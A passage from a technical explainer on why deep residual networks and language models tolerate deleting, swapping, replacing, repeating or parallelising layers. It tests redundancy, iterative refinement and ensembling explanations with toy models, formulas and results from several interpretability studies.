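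A factor of $1/n$ let Dherin and Munn train networks with thousands of layers without normalisation, but these were less accurate than normalised networks. A factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ recovered much of the lost accuracy. The larger factor gives interactions between layers more weight, so networks may benefit from these interactions, but it also increases each layer's own contribution.

Each member of an ordinary ensemble has its own weights, is trained separately and can make a prediction by itself. Dherin and Munn note that the paths of a residual network share their weights, which makes the analogy inexact. There are $2^n$ paths but only $n$ sets of weights. Training also adjusts all the layers together to improve the combined output, so no path has to make a prediction by itself. Paths can still be useful for analysis. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) isolates the paths of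 a language model that skip attention, to estimate which tokens the model is likely to predict after a given token without running the model on any text.

If the number of paths determined performance, it would not matter whether the functions ran one after another or side by side. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) tested this in *Multi-Residual Networks* by training shallow networks with four functions side by side in each module. Each had about as many parameters as a deeper ordinary network, and roughly as many paths or more. The table gives median errors on CIFAR-10 over five runs.

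| Parameters | Ordinary network | Error | Four functions per module | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75% | 8 layers | 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27% | 20 layers | 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02% | 30 layers | 5.89% |

Depth was clearly useful in the smallest pair, where the shallow network did worse despite having at least as many paths. Beyond about 20 layers, running the functions side by side worked as well as running them in sequence. This supports the idea that very deep networks don't need all their layers to build on one another. It doesn't show that an ordinary 110-layer network learns to use its layers in parallel, because the shallow networks were built to run them that way.

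Smooth degradation is also weaker evidence for ensembling than Veit and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example of refinement, each of ten layers removes 30% of the remaining error. The intact model leaves 2.8% of the initial error, and deleting one, two, three or four layers raises this to 4.0%, 5.8%, 8.2% or 11.8%. The rise is smooth even though every update depends on the ones before it. An error rate can also rise smoothly when individual predictions fail abruptly, if different images fail after different numbers of deletions.

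### Averaging out errors

In a weaker form of the ensemble claim, which doesn't depend on counting paths, every layer pushes the output towards the right answer but with its own error. When the updates are added together, the useful part accumulates and the errors partly cancel.

To make this precise, multiply each layer's contribution to the output by the number of layers $L$ and treat the result as that layer's estimate of the target. The output is then the average of $L$ estimates. If $e_l$ is the error of layer $l$'s estimate, the expected squared error of the output is

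$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_l e_l\Big)^2\right] = \frac{1}{L^2}\big(L A + L(L-1)\,C\big) = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

Here $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer's estimate, and $C$ is the average product of the errors of two different layers. If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, $C$ is zero and the squared error falls as $1/L$. Adding layers does not remove any error that they share. With $A = 1$ and $C = 0.1$, the squared error is 0.175 for 12 layers and 0.128 for 32, and it never falls below 0.1.

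*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a toy model in which it applies exactly. The model receives a list of labelled items and must find the two most similar to a new item and average their labels. Every attention layer works from the same unchanged list, so no layer can use another's result. As the researchers added layers, the loss fell towards a plateau, and its distance from the plateau shrank roughly as $1/L$. They attribute the plateau to an error shared by all the layers, because their attention was too smooth to give exactly half the weight to each of the two correct items.

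Averaging didn't always help. When the task was to copy the label of a single matching item, layers beyond the first added nothing. In a variant where the list could change from layer to layer, extra layers still helped when the task was to average two labels, but not when it was to average 16.

Peng and colleagues warn that the formula doesn't by itself imply that the loss falls as $1/L$, because both $A$ and $C$ can change as a model gets deeper. The formula is an identity that holds for any sum, even one whose terms depend heavily on each other, and Peng and colleagues also apply it to such a model. Evidence for ensembling therefore has to come from the values of $A$ and $C$, and from whether the layers' contributions stay the same after a deletion. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that this kind of averaging, perhaps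 within groups of layers that share a function, explains how loss falls with depth in language models.

The formula also shows how ensembling differs from redundancy. If 32 layers have uncorrelated errors, and the final normalisation makes up for the smaller total after a deletion, deleting one layer raises the squared error from $A/32$ to $A/31$, or by 3.2%. Deleting two raises it by 6.7%, and deleting 16 doubles it. If the layers were instead exact copies, $A$ and $C$ would be equal, and the squared error would not change until the last copy was deleted.

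In an ensemble, every layer improves the output, but none is indispensable. Each deletion should do a little harm, which top-1 agreement can easily miss but a precise measurement of the loss should detect. The harm should also be smaller in models with more layers, which agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that deeper models tolerate deletion better. But they also point out that GPT-2 models have fewer parameters per layer than Pythia models, so deleting a layer removes less of the model, which would reduce the harm under any of the explanations.

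### Prediction and suppression neurons

Lad and colleagues looked for an ensemble among MLP neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Ignoring the final normalisation, $w_{\text{out}}W_U$ gives the vector's direct effect on every token's logit.

They classified neurons by the shape of this distribution of effects, following *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). A prediction neuron barely affects most tokens but strongly raises the logits of a few, so its distribution has high kurtosis (a few extreme values) and a positive skew. A suppression neuron's distribution also has high kurtosis, but its skew is negative because the neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens.

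Across eleven models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle layer. They were most common at about 85% of the model's depth and became rarer in the last few layers, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, several times the proportions in GPT-2 and Pythia.

As prediction neurons became more common, the logit lens's predictions approached the final output faster. We would expect this if many neurons together made the right tokens more likely, but the timing alone doesn't show that they cause the change. In some models the predictions approached the output even faster after prediction neurons had become rarer, so other components must also contribute, possibly the neurons that suppress features near the output.

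Lad and colleagues ran a more specific test of whether several neurons together predict a token better than one. They collected 24-token passages, half of them followed by a token ending in "-ing". They chose 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token ended in "-ing". Some probes used a single neuron, and others used a group of the most accurate neurons.

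Every group did better than any single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which were about as accurate as the model, while groups of prediction neurons exceeded the model's average accuracy.

Combining the neurons would not have helped if they had all carried the same signal with the same errors, so the result suggests that their errors are at least partly different, as an ensemble requires. When errors are independent, combining can improve accuracy a great deal. For example, a majority vote of nine independent detectors that are each right 70% of the time is right about 90% of the time.

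The comparison with the model is less informative. A probe is trained on labelled examples to answer a single yes-or-no question, whereas the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The probe also learns its own weight for each neuron, while the model combines the neurons through their fixed output vectors, which may be less effective. Lad and colleagues did not remove any of the 32 neurons to test whether the model's prediction changed.

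Even a true ensemble of neurons wouldn't explain why a model can lose a whole layer. If most of the neurons that promote "-ing" are in one layer, deleting that layer removes most of them at once. For layers to form an ensemble, the neurons would have to be spread over many layers, and those in later layers would have to contribute about the same amount when earlier layers are missing. The probes test neither condition. Rushing and Nanda observed neurons that reduce their suppression after a head is ablated, which violates the second condition.

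### Training with missing layers

Training can keep a network from relying on any particular layer. Stochastic depth, a method for residual image networks, skips a different random set of modules on each batch. LayerDrop, which Fan, Grave and Joulin proposed in 2019, applies the same idea to transformer layers.

A simple case shows why this should spread the work among layers. Suppose that layer $l$ contributes a fixed amount $c_l$ towards a target $y$. Training keeps each layer with probability $p$ and divides its contribution by $p$, so that the average total stays the same. The expected squared error is

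$$\Big(y - \sum_l c_l\Big)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_l c_l^2$$

The second term penalises large individual contributions. With $y = 1$, ten layers and $p = 0.8$, the penalty is 0.25 if one layer makes the whole contribution and 0.025 if all ten contribute 0.1 each.

Spreading the work in this way is compatible with ensembling, but it doesn't require the layers' errors to be independent. Ten copies of the same layer would have the same low penalty. Later layers in a real network can respond to earlier ones, so training could also favour repair.

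Veit and colleagues deleted single modules from a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more resilient than an ordinary one. The main improvement was at the modules that reduce resolution. They conclude that ordinary residual networks already depend little on individual modules. The networks' robustness therefore doesn't require training with missing layers, and the same is true of transformers such as Pythia.

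## Swapping, replacing, repeating and parallelising layers as tests

All three explanations are consistent with damage growing gradually as more layers are deleted, so deletion alone can't distinguish them. Other interventions keep every layer running but change layers' positions, inputs or weights. Simple models in which the cause of the robustness is known show which of these interventions could tell the explanations apart.

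### Three models with twelve layers

The three models here are hypothetical. Each has 12 layers and represents one explanation in its simplest form.

The refinement model extends the earlier ten-layer example to 12 layers, with a single number $h$ that starts at 0 and a target of 1:

$$h \leftarrow h + 0.3\,(1 - h)$$

After 12 layers the error is $0.7^{12}$, or 0.014. Deleting any one layer leaves 11 steps and an error of 0.020, but later layers compensate for more of the loss when the deleted layer is earlier. The first layer's update is 0.3, and deleting it lowers the output by only 0.006, so later layers make up for 98% of the loss. The last layer's update is only 0.006, and there are no later layers to make up for its loss.

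The ensembling model averages one estimate per layer, and the estimates have independent errors of variance 1. With twelve layers, deleting one raises the output's variance from 1/12 to 1/11, an increase of 9%. Deleting six doubles it, from 1/12 to 1/6.

In the redundancy model, three of the 12 layers write each feature, and one copy is enough. The model loses a feature only when all three of its layers are gone. If the three layers are a random choice for each feature, deleting $k$ layers loses a share of

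$$\binom{k}{3}\Big/\binom{12}{3}$$

| Layers deleted | Refinement: error | Ensembling: variance | Redundancy: features lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.111 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 9% |
| 9 | 0.343 | 0.333 | 38% |

All three curves are smooth. Each feature in the redundancy model disappears suddenly, but different features depend on different layers, so the total harm rises gradually. In all three models, deleting three layers does more than three times the harm of deleting one, so this extra harm is not specific to duplicated layers.

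### What the other interventions should do

Swapping two layers does no harm in the simple models of redundancy, iterative refinement and ensembling. In the refinement model, every layer performs the same step, and in the other two, no layer's output depends on the other layers' outputs. If swapping two layers in a transformer does do harm, at least one layer depends on receiving its input in a particular state, and none of the three models includes such a dependence.

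A harmless swap doesn't show that two layers are independent, though. Suppose layer $b$ follows layer $a$. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be their updates when both read the same stream $h$, and let $J_a$ and $J_b$ be the derivatives of those updates. To first order, the stream after both layers is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{in the trained order:}\quad & h + f_a + f_b + J_b f_a\\
\text{swapped:}\quad & h + f_a + f_b + J_a f_b\\
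\text{in parallel:}\quad & h + f_a + f_b
\end{aligned}$$

The term $J_b f_a$ is the response of layer $b$ to layer $a$'s output. Running the layers in parallel, so that both receive the same input, removes this response. Swapping them replaces it with $J_a f_b$, and the two terms can cancel even when both are large. In the refinement model both equal $-0.09(1-h)$, so the swap has no effect even though each layer depends strongly on the one before.

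Running all 12 layers in parallel distinguishes refinement from redundancy and ensembling. Every refinement layer then reads $h = 0$ and writes 0.3, so the result is 3.6 if the outputs are summed and 0.3 if they are averaged, both far from the target of 1. The redundancy and ensembling models are unaffected because their layers don't use each other's output. The test needs a long stretch of layers, because running only two refinement layers in parallel and summing their updates would slightly improve the result, leaving 40% of the error compared with 49% in sequence.

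Replacement puts a copy of one layer's weights in another layer's place. This changes nothing in the refinement model. In the redundancy model it does exactly as much harm as deletion, since the overwritten layer's features are gone and an extra copy of another layer's features adds nothing. In the ensembling model it is worse than deletion, because one layer's error now counts twice. The variance becomes $(10 + 2^2)/144$, an increase of 17%, compared with 9% for deletion. The difference grows quickly with the number of copies. If one layer's weights fill six of the 12 places, the variance is 3.5 times the original, while deleting six layers doubles it.

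Running one layer twice while keeping the others lowers the refinement error from 0.014 to 0.010. It raises the ensembling variance by about 7% and leaves the redundancy model unchanged.

The predictions of iterative refinement assume that the layers' steps are interchangeable. If each layer instead corrects different features, replacing a layer does about as much harm as deleting it, and repeating a layer stops having any effect once the features it corrects are right.

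### Rearranging the middle of a language model

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried most of these interventions on pretrained models in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. The title compares layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding something to it. They mainly tested Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, but also BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a whole text at once and is mostly used to classify it.

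The researchers altered a stretch of middle layers, lengthening it from one test to the next, and left the first and last few layers unchanged. They tested Llama on science questions (ARC), common-sense questions (HellaSwag), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and predicting the last word of passages (LAMBADA). They rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's score, then took the median. They did not retrain Llama, but the standard evaluation of BERT includes some fine-tuning, so BERT could adapt to the changes.

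| Variant, from least to most harmful | What happens in the middle stretch |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All layers read the same input, and the average of their outputs goes back through them, for three passes |
| Random order | Each layer runs once, in a shuffled order (average of 10 shuffles) |
| Reverse order | Each layer runs once, last to first |
| Parallel | All layers read the same input once, and the next layer receives the average |
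| Skipping | No layer runs |
| Middle repeat | Copies of the centre layer take every place |

Most of the variants degraded performance gradually as the stretch of altered layers grew. Both reordered versions did better than skipping, so the middle layers still contribute something useful when they receive the residual stream in a different state from usual. Negligible updates therefore can't be the whole explanation for this stretch. The result doesn't favour any of the other explanations, because all three simple models get worse when layers are removed but not when they are reordered.

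However, reordering the layers did cause damage, and reversing them was more harmful than shuffling them. Sun and colleagues point out that any shuffle preserves at least as much of the original order as a reversal. On average, a random shuffle keeps half of the pairs of layers in their trained order, while a reversal keeps none. The order of the layers therefore matters to some extent, as Veit and colleagues' swaps had suggested for image networks.

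The parallel results are harder to interpret because the layers' outputs are averaged. If ten layers would each have added one unit in some direction, averaging adds one unit in total instead of ten. The rest of the stream keeps its full size, so even a perfect ensemble would lose most of its influence. Running the parallel block three times would add three units, and running it ten times would add all ten. Sun and colleagues found that this looping helped, and that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers in parallel. They had expected looping to help because some layers may contribute only after others have supplied the right input, but the averaging alone could produce the same proportion.

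Refinement also predicts that about ten passes are needed to match ten layers. With more passes, a refinement step should stop changing the representation once the error is gone, whereas a fixed contribution would keep adding up. Extra passes did harm in these tests. When the stretch contained only the centre layer, running it three times made the model worse than the intact one. Repeating layers two or three times in Llama 2 7B never beat the original model either.

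Middle repeat, which replaces the middle layers with copies of one of them, gives the clearest result. It was far worse than skipping the same layers, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. Copies should have done nearly as well as the originals if the middle layers were interchangeable steps, and no worse than skipping if they were duplicates. Only the ensembling model predicts that copies do worse than skipping, because they give one layer's contribution too much weight.

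The model's internal streams support this reading. With 27 of the 32 layers running, skipping preserved the usual pattern of similarity between streams at different depths. Middle repeat made the streams less similar, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues compare the centre layer to a painter who repeatedly adds wheels to the same canvas. A layer that corrected errors would have stopped making the same change once the error was gone. However, the centre layer may correct errors on its normal input and fail only after its own copies have pushed the stream outside the range it was trained on.

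### Tasks that depend on order

Performance fell most steeply on GSM8K and ARC for most variants, including skipping, reversal and parallel execution. With parallel execution, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande do.

In one example, the parallel version of Llama set up every step of a shopping problem correctly but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. We would expect this error if multiplication needs one layer to use another's intermediate result, a kind of computation that none of the three explanations covers.

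Answer length could explain part of the difference on GSM8K. Suppose an intervention makes 1% of tokens wrong and any wrong token spoils the solution. A one-token answer would be correct 99% of the time, but a 60-token solution only about 55% of the time. Length can't explain the drop on ARC, where the model only has to choose an option. Skipping layers also hurt both benchmarks badly, so part of their sensitivity is to damage in general rather than to a change of order.

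Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) supports the general pattern with a different measure, perplexity. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity by only 2.9, while shuffling the early layers or the last two did much more damage. Running a stretch in parallel gave results similar to shuffling it, and deleting one layer did more harm than running two neighbours in parallel. The refinement model also tolerates parallel pairs, so that last result doesn't count against refinement.

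### Replacement against swapping

Middle repeat changes many layers at once. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares replacement and swapping one pair of layers at a time. Let $p$ be the intact model's next-token distribution, $p_{i \leftarrow j}$ the distribution after a copy of layer $j$ replaces layer $i$, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ the distribution after the two swap places. The two measures are

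$$d_{\text{repl}} = \max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i \leftarrow j})\right],\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j \leftarrow i})\right]\right)$$

$$d_{\text{swap}} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i \leftrightarrow j})\right]$$

where the averages run over a set of prompts. Replacement takes the worse of its two directions, while a swap has only one.

Garcia measured the effect of replacement for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, using 100 prompts. The divergence was below 0.10 nats for 98 pairs and below 0.05 nats for 18. Nearly all of the ten pairs with the lowest divergence were within layers 4 to 8. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2 nats.

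These low values alone could mean that the layers compute similar functions or that none of them does much. Comparing replacement with deletion helps to separate the two explanations. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, and replacing it with a copy of layer 4 raised it by 6.6%. Deleting layer 4 raised perplexity by 5.6%, and replacing it with a copy of layer 5 raised it by 5.5%. Even for the most replaceable pair in the model, a copy was little or no better than deletion, so the layers do contribute something that a neighbour can't supply.

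Two newer models gave very different results:

| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 102, up to three layers apart | 31, all neighbours |
| Lowest replacement divergence | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Lowest swap divergence | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Rise in perplexity, best single deletion of those compared | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Rise after three deletions chosen by swap divergence | 10.2% | 40.3% |
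| Rise after three deletions chosen by replacement divergence | 48.1% | 39.1% |

In Qwen3, changing the order of neighbouring layers does much less harm than losing the function of either one. Swapping layers 25 and 26 gave a divergence of 0.056, compared with 0.334 for replacement. In Llama 3.1, replacement was also worse than swapping for every pair, but both divergences were small for most pairs.

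Converting the perplexities to nats allows a rough comparison with deletion. In Qwen3, the most replaceable pair was layers 15 and 17, at 0.171. Deleting layer 17 raised the loss by only about 0.03 nats, and deleting layers 15 and 20 together raised it by about 0.04. Replacing a layer with a copy of another therefore did several times more harm here than deleting it, as the ensembling model predicts. The reverse held in Llama 3.1, where replacement between layers 11 and 12 gave 0.005 but deleting layer 11 raised the loss by about 0.09 nats. It looks as if these two layers perform nearly the same step and the model needs both steps, but either layer can perform them.

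So the test points to different explanations in different models. The comparison is only approximate, because Garcia measured the divergences and the perplexities on different text, and a rise in loss is not exactly a KL divergence. The preprint's numbers also need caution. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, it gives a divergence of 0.036 in the worse direction and an average of 0.001 over both directions, but divergences can't be negative, so the average should be at least 0.018.

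Garcia argues that a layer with low swap divergence is safer to delete, because layers that can change places must contribute almost independently. Deletions in Qwen3 support this advice, but in Llama 3.1 choosing layers by swap divergence had no advantage. Layers that can change places are also not always independent. In the refinement model, they swap perfectly but depend strongly on each other. An appendix to Garcia's preprint gives the effect of a swap as the difference between two responses, which may cancel.

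The gap between replacement and swapping grows during training. In Pythia 410M, the average difference between the two divergences for neighbouring layers rose from 0.035 nats before training to 0.263 at the end. In Pythia 1.4B it rose from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. Training makes neighbours harder to substitute for each other than to reorder, the opposite of what we would expect if training mainly produced duplicates. However, swapping has a clear advantage only when the layers are close together. In Qwen3, swapping neighbours did less than half the damage of replacement on average, but swapping layers three places apart did nearly as much damage as replacement.

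### What a swapped layer writes

Lad and colleagues compared swapping two adjacent layers with deleting the earlier one. For layers 3 and 4, the swap runs layer 4 first and layer 3 second, while the deletion runs only layer 4. In the middle of the models, running the earlier layer late did less harm than skipping it. They take this as a sign that some of the operations commute, and note that an earlier study found the same in image transformers.

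Swapping the first two layers ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same.

They also used cosine similarity to examine the swapped layers' outputs in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, which is more informative than measuring the damage alone. In the ensembling model, a layer produces the same output wherever it runs. In a refinement process, a layer moved one place earlier receives the error its predecessor would have received, so its output should look more like the predecessor's usual output.

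Both patterns appeared, at different depths. Before the midpoint, in the part of the model that Lad and colleagues associate with building features, an MLP that was moved earlier produced output closer to that of the layer it displaced than to its own usual output. In the later part, where predictions form, moved MLPs produced roughly their usual output, which was nearly orthogonal to that of their neighbours. It seems that earlier layers adapt to the state of the residual stream, while later ones make separate contributions. Cosine similarity ignores the size of an update, so a later layer could still respond to a swap by scaling its output up or down.

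Attention heads in the second half of each model became more alike in GPT-2 XL but more sensitive to their position in Pythia. This may be one reason why Pythia tolerates reordering less well.

### Running a block twice

Middle repeat failed, but it also removed all the other layers in the stretch, so it doesn't show that repetition always does harm. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) kept all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B and ran one contiguous block a second time. They tried every possible block on questions from six subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Repeating layers 18 to 22 worked best, raising accuracy above that of the original model.

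Refinement predicts a gain from extra steps, but this gain is weak evidence for it. A 36-layer model has 666 contiguous blocks, and the best of so many would probably look good partly by chance. Most models of this kind also have some answers close to the decision boundary, which a small change in confidence can correct. The failures were more systematic. Repeating or skipping a block with layers from both sides of layer 6 made accuracy collapse, which suggests that the residual stream changes form there. Garcia also found layer 6 unusually important in the same model, where deleting it raised perplexity by 74%.

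Repetition looks more powerful when each question can have its own sequence of layers. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searches for sequences of skipped and repeated layers that make a pretrained model answer a given question correctly. Westerhoff and colleagues reran the search on six models and confirmed that repeating layers corrects more answers than skipping them and that harder questions need longer sequences.

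But the search checks each candidate sequence against the right answer, so it can succeed by finding any change that happens to push the model to that answer. Two of Westerhoff and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. Undoing a single change in a successful sequence usually brought the wrong answer back, and wrong answers close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as distant ones. When the prompt already fixed the answer format, a network trained to pick a sequence in advance ranked the ordinary layer order first for every model. If extra passes reliably refined the estimate, it should have been possible to choose them without knowing the answer.

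Lad and colleagues ran each layer twice within blocks of five. Repeating layers in the second half of the models made the predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80 to 90% of the depth improved benchmark scores. Further refinement would have this effect, but so would adding the same contribution towards the favoured token twice.

### Predictions and results

The table compares the simplest form of each explanation with the results. Reordering layers causes some damage that none of the explanations predicts, and the effect of replacing a single layer depends on the model.

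| Intervention | Redundancy | Refinement | Ensembling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete more and more layers | Smooth rise in damage | Smooth rise | Smooth rise | Mostly a smooth rise |
| Swap neighbours | No harm | No harm | No harm | Less harm than deletion in the middle; catastrophic at the first layer |
| Reorder a long stretch | No harm | No harm | No harm | Gradual damage, but less than skipping |
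| Run a long stretch in parallel | No harm if summed | Overshoots if summed, stops short if averaged | No harm if summed | Averaged: less harm than skipping, and looping helps |
| Replace one layer with a copy of another | Same as deletion | No harm | Worse than deletion | About the same in GPT-2 Medium, better in Llama 3.1 8B, worse in Qwen3 8B |
| Fill a stretch with copies of one layer | No worse than skipping | No harm | Much worse than skipping | Much worse in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large |
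| Run layers again, keeping the rest | No change | Improvement | Slight harm | Harm in Llama 2 7B; improvement for the best block in Qwen3 8B |

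## Dependence between layers and the fall of loss with depth

Replacing or reordering layers tests their independence only indirectly, through the damage to the output. A more direct test is to delete one layer and measure how much each later layer's update changes. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts ran this test to find out whether deep models build new results on earlier ones or only spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

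### How a missing layer changes later updates

They ran a prompt through the intact model and recorded every update. Then they deleted layer $s$, ran the same prompt again and computed the relative change in the update of each later layer $l$:

$$\frac{\|f_l(\bar h_l)-f_l(h_l)\|}{\|f_l(h_l)\|}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ writes the same thing as before. They also measured the change in output as the distance $\|y-\bar y\|$ between the two vectors of next-token probabilities. Most of their results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random GSM8K problems. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to altered layers. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest change over all positions and prompts, since a late layer might matter only on the rare tokens that need a long computation.

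If the deleted layer was redundant, neither measure should change much, and in an ensemble only the output should change much. In the earlier refinement example, where each layer removes 30% of the remaining error, deleting a layer makes the error that each later layer receives $1/0.7$ times as large, so every later update grows by 43%.

Deleting a layer in the first half of Llama strongly affected the layers after it. Deleting a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, but changed the output about as much as deleting an early one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half performs important but mostly independent computations.

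Taking the maximum over tokens strengthens the evidence that later layers depend weakly on earlier ones, but weakens the evidence that layers matter to the output. If even the largest change in a later update is small, the layers respond weakly on every token in the sample. But a single token can give a layer a high importance score, so the layer may have little effect on the output for most other tokens. High importance scores therefore count against plain redundancy on at least some tokens, and they don't contradict the mild average damage that Lad and colleagues found.

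Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of Llama as refining the output distribution. They support this with the logit lens, whose predictions begin to approach the final output at about the depth where the layers stop influencing each other. But independent contributions from layers can also bring the lens's predictions closer to the final output, as the example of "the" and "sofa" showed. If refinement requires a layer to respond to the error left by earlier layers, the second half looks more like an ensemble.

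Still, weak responses don't rule out refinement in small steps. If 40 layers each remove 5% of the remaining error, deleting the first makes each later update only 5.3% larger, but the increases across the other 39 layers together make up for 86% of the missing update. The measure also has no sign, so it can't show whether a later layer's change offsets the deletion or adds to the harm.

The same caution helps reconcile this result with the repair that McGrath and colleagues measured. They measured a single token's logit, which depends on one direction in the stream, while the relative change covers all directions. Suppose a deleted update has length 10, but only 0.5 of it points in the direction that raises the top token's logit. A 5% change to a later update of length 10 can fully restore that logit if the change points in that direction.

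### Small updates in the second half

Part of the independence may come from the size of the updates. Csordás and colleagues divided the norm of each update by the norm of the stream it enters. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions showed a similar drop. They expected some decline because the stream grows with depth, while weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages later layers from growing to match it.

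A small update barely changes the next layer's normalised input, so removing it will hardly change that layer's output, even if the layer depends on its input. The second-half layers may therefore be independent because each one makes only a small change, rather than because they are insensitive to each other's updates. They can still matter to the output if their updates point in directions that the unembedding is sensitive to.

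The Qwen 3 models departed from this pattern. The relative size of their late updates was more stable, and the 32-billion-parameter version used all its layers. Its early layers seemed to work independently, without building on each other's results from earlier positions. The model began to combine information across positions at about layer 40, and a single layer gathered most of it.

### Effects on later tokens

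Attention lets later positions use what a layer computes at earlier ones. To measure how much they do, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position, deleted a layer up to that position, and recorded the changes after it. Deleting second-half layers, except for a few at the very top, had almost no effect on later tokens, so these layers seem to work on the current prediction without producing intermediate results that other tokens use. The difference between the halves remained after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

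Some decline is unavoidable because attention in layer $l$ reads the streams that enter layer $l$. Only layers above $s$ can therefore read what layer $s$ wrote at an earlier position, and no layer can read the final layer's update. This explains a gradual decline towards the top of the model, but not a sharp drop halfway up.

The researchers also measured local effects by removing one layer's update from the input of a later layer without letting the change spread through the layers between them. Across token positions, only a few pairs of layers interacted strongly, and the two layers weren't always close together. The researchers compare these pairs to known mechanisms such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. So even in a model whose later layers are mostly independent, some layers build on specific earlier ones.

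### Harder problems don't use more layers

A transformer has no loop inside a single pass, so a layer can use an intermediate result only if an earlier layer has already computed it. If a model solves a problem in steps within one pass, problems with more steps should need deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

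$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

They computed it for mathematics problems of varying difficulty and for questions that chain together different numbers of facts, using 20 random examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of facts in either the Llama or the Qwen models.

Another possible explanation for the mathematics result is that a written solution divides a hard problem into many tokens, each of which may be no harder to predict than a token in an easy solution. This applies less to the chained questions because their answers are short. However, a model that can't chain the facts wouldn't use extra layers either, and the examples were chosen at random, not limited to questions the model could answer. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

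In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and to versions of those models that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. One measure is the layer at which the KL divergence of the logit lens's prediction from the final output first falls below half its maximum. The table gives that layer for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME (a mathematics competition for strong high-school students), in order of rising difficulty.

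| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Its reasoning version | 48 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Its reasoning version | 64 | 58 | 55 | 57 |

Neither harder problems nor reasoning training moved the transition much. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better because they compute over more tokens rather than more deeply at each one.

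Their estimate of how much depth is left over is less certain because it depends on the measure. On HellaSwag, the base 32B model reaches its transition at 69% of its depth by the cosine between updates and the stream, 95% by the KL measure, and 97% by agreement between the top five tokens. The measures can also fail. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the KL measure puts the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tests.

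### Matching a small model to a large one

If a deeper model uses its extra layers for new computations, a shallower model should contain nothing that corresponds to those computations. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small one's and measured the relative error.

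The best matches lay along a diagonal, so a layer halfway through the small model corresponded most closely to one halfway through the large model. If the large model had repeated the small one's computation and then added new stages, its first 28 layers would have matched the small model's and the rest would have been hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

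A diagonal can appear even if the models' intermediate steps differ. Both models start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions, so early streams will resemble each other because both are close to the input, and late ones because both are close to the output. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, because training so many maps took 80 days of GPU time. Smaller steps along the same route would be consistent with refinement, but also with an ensemble that has more members.

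### The same test in protein models

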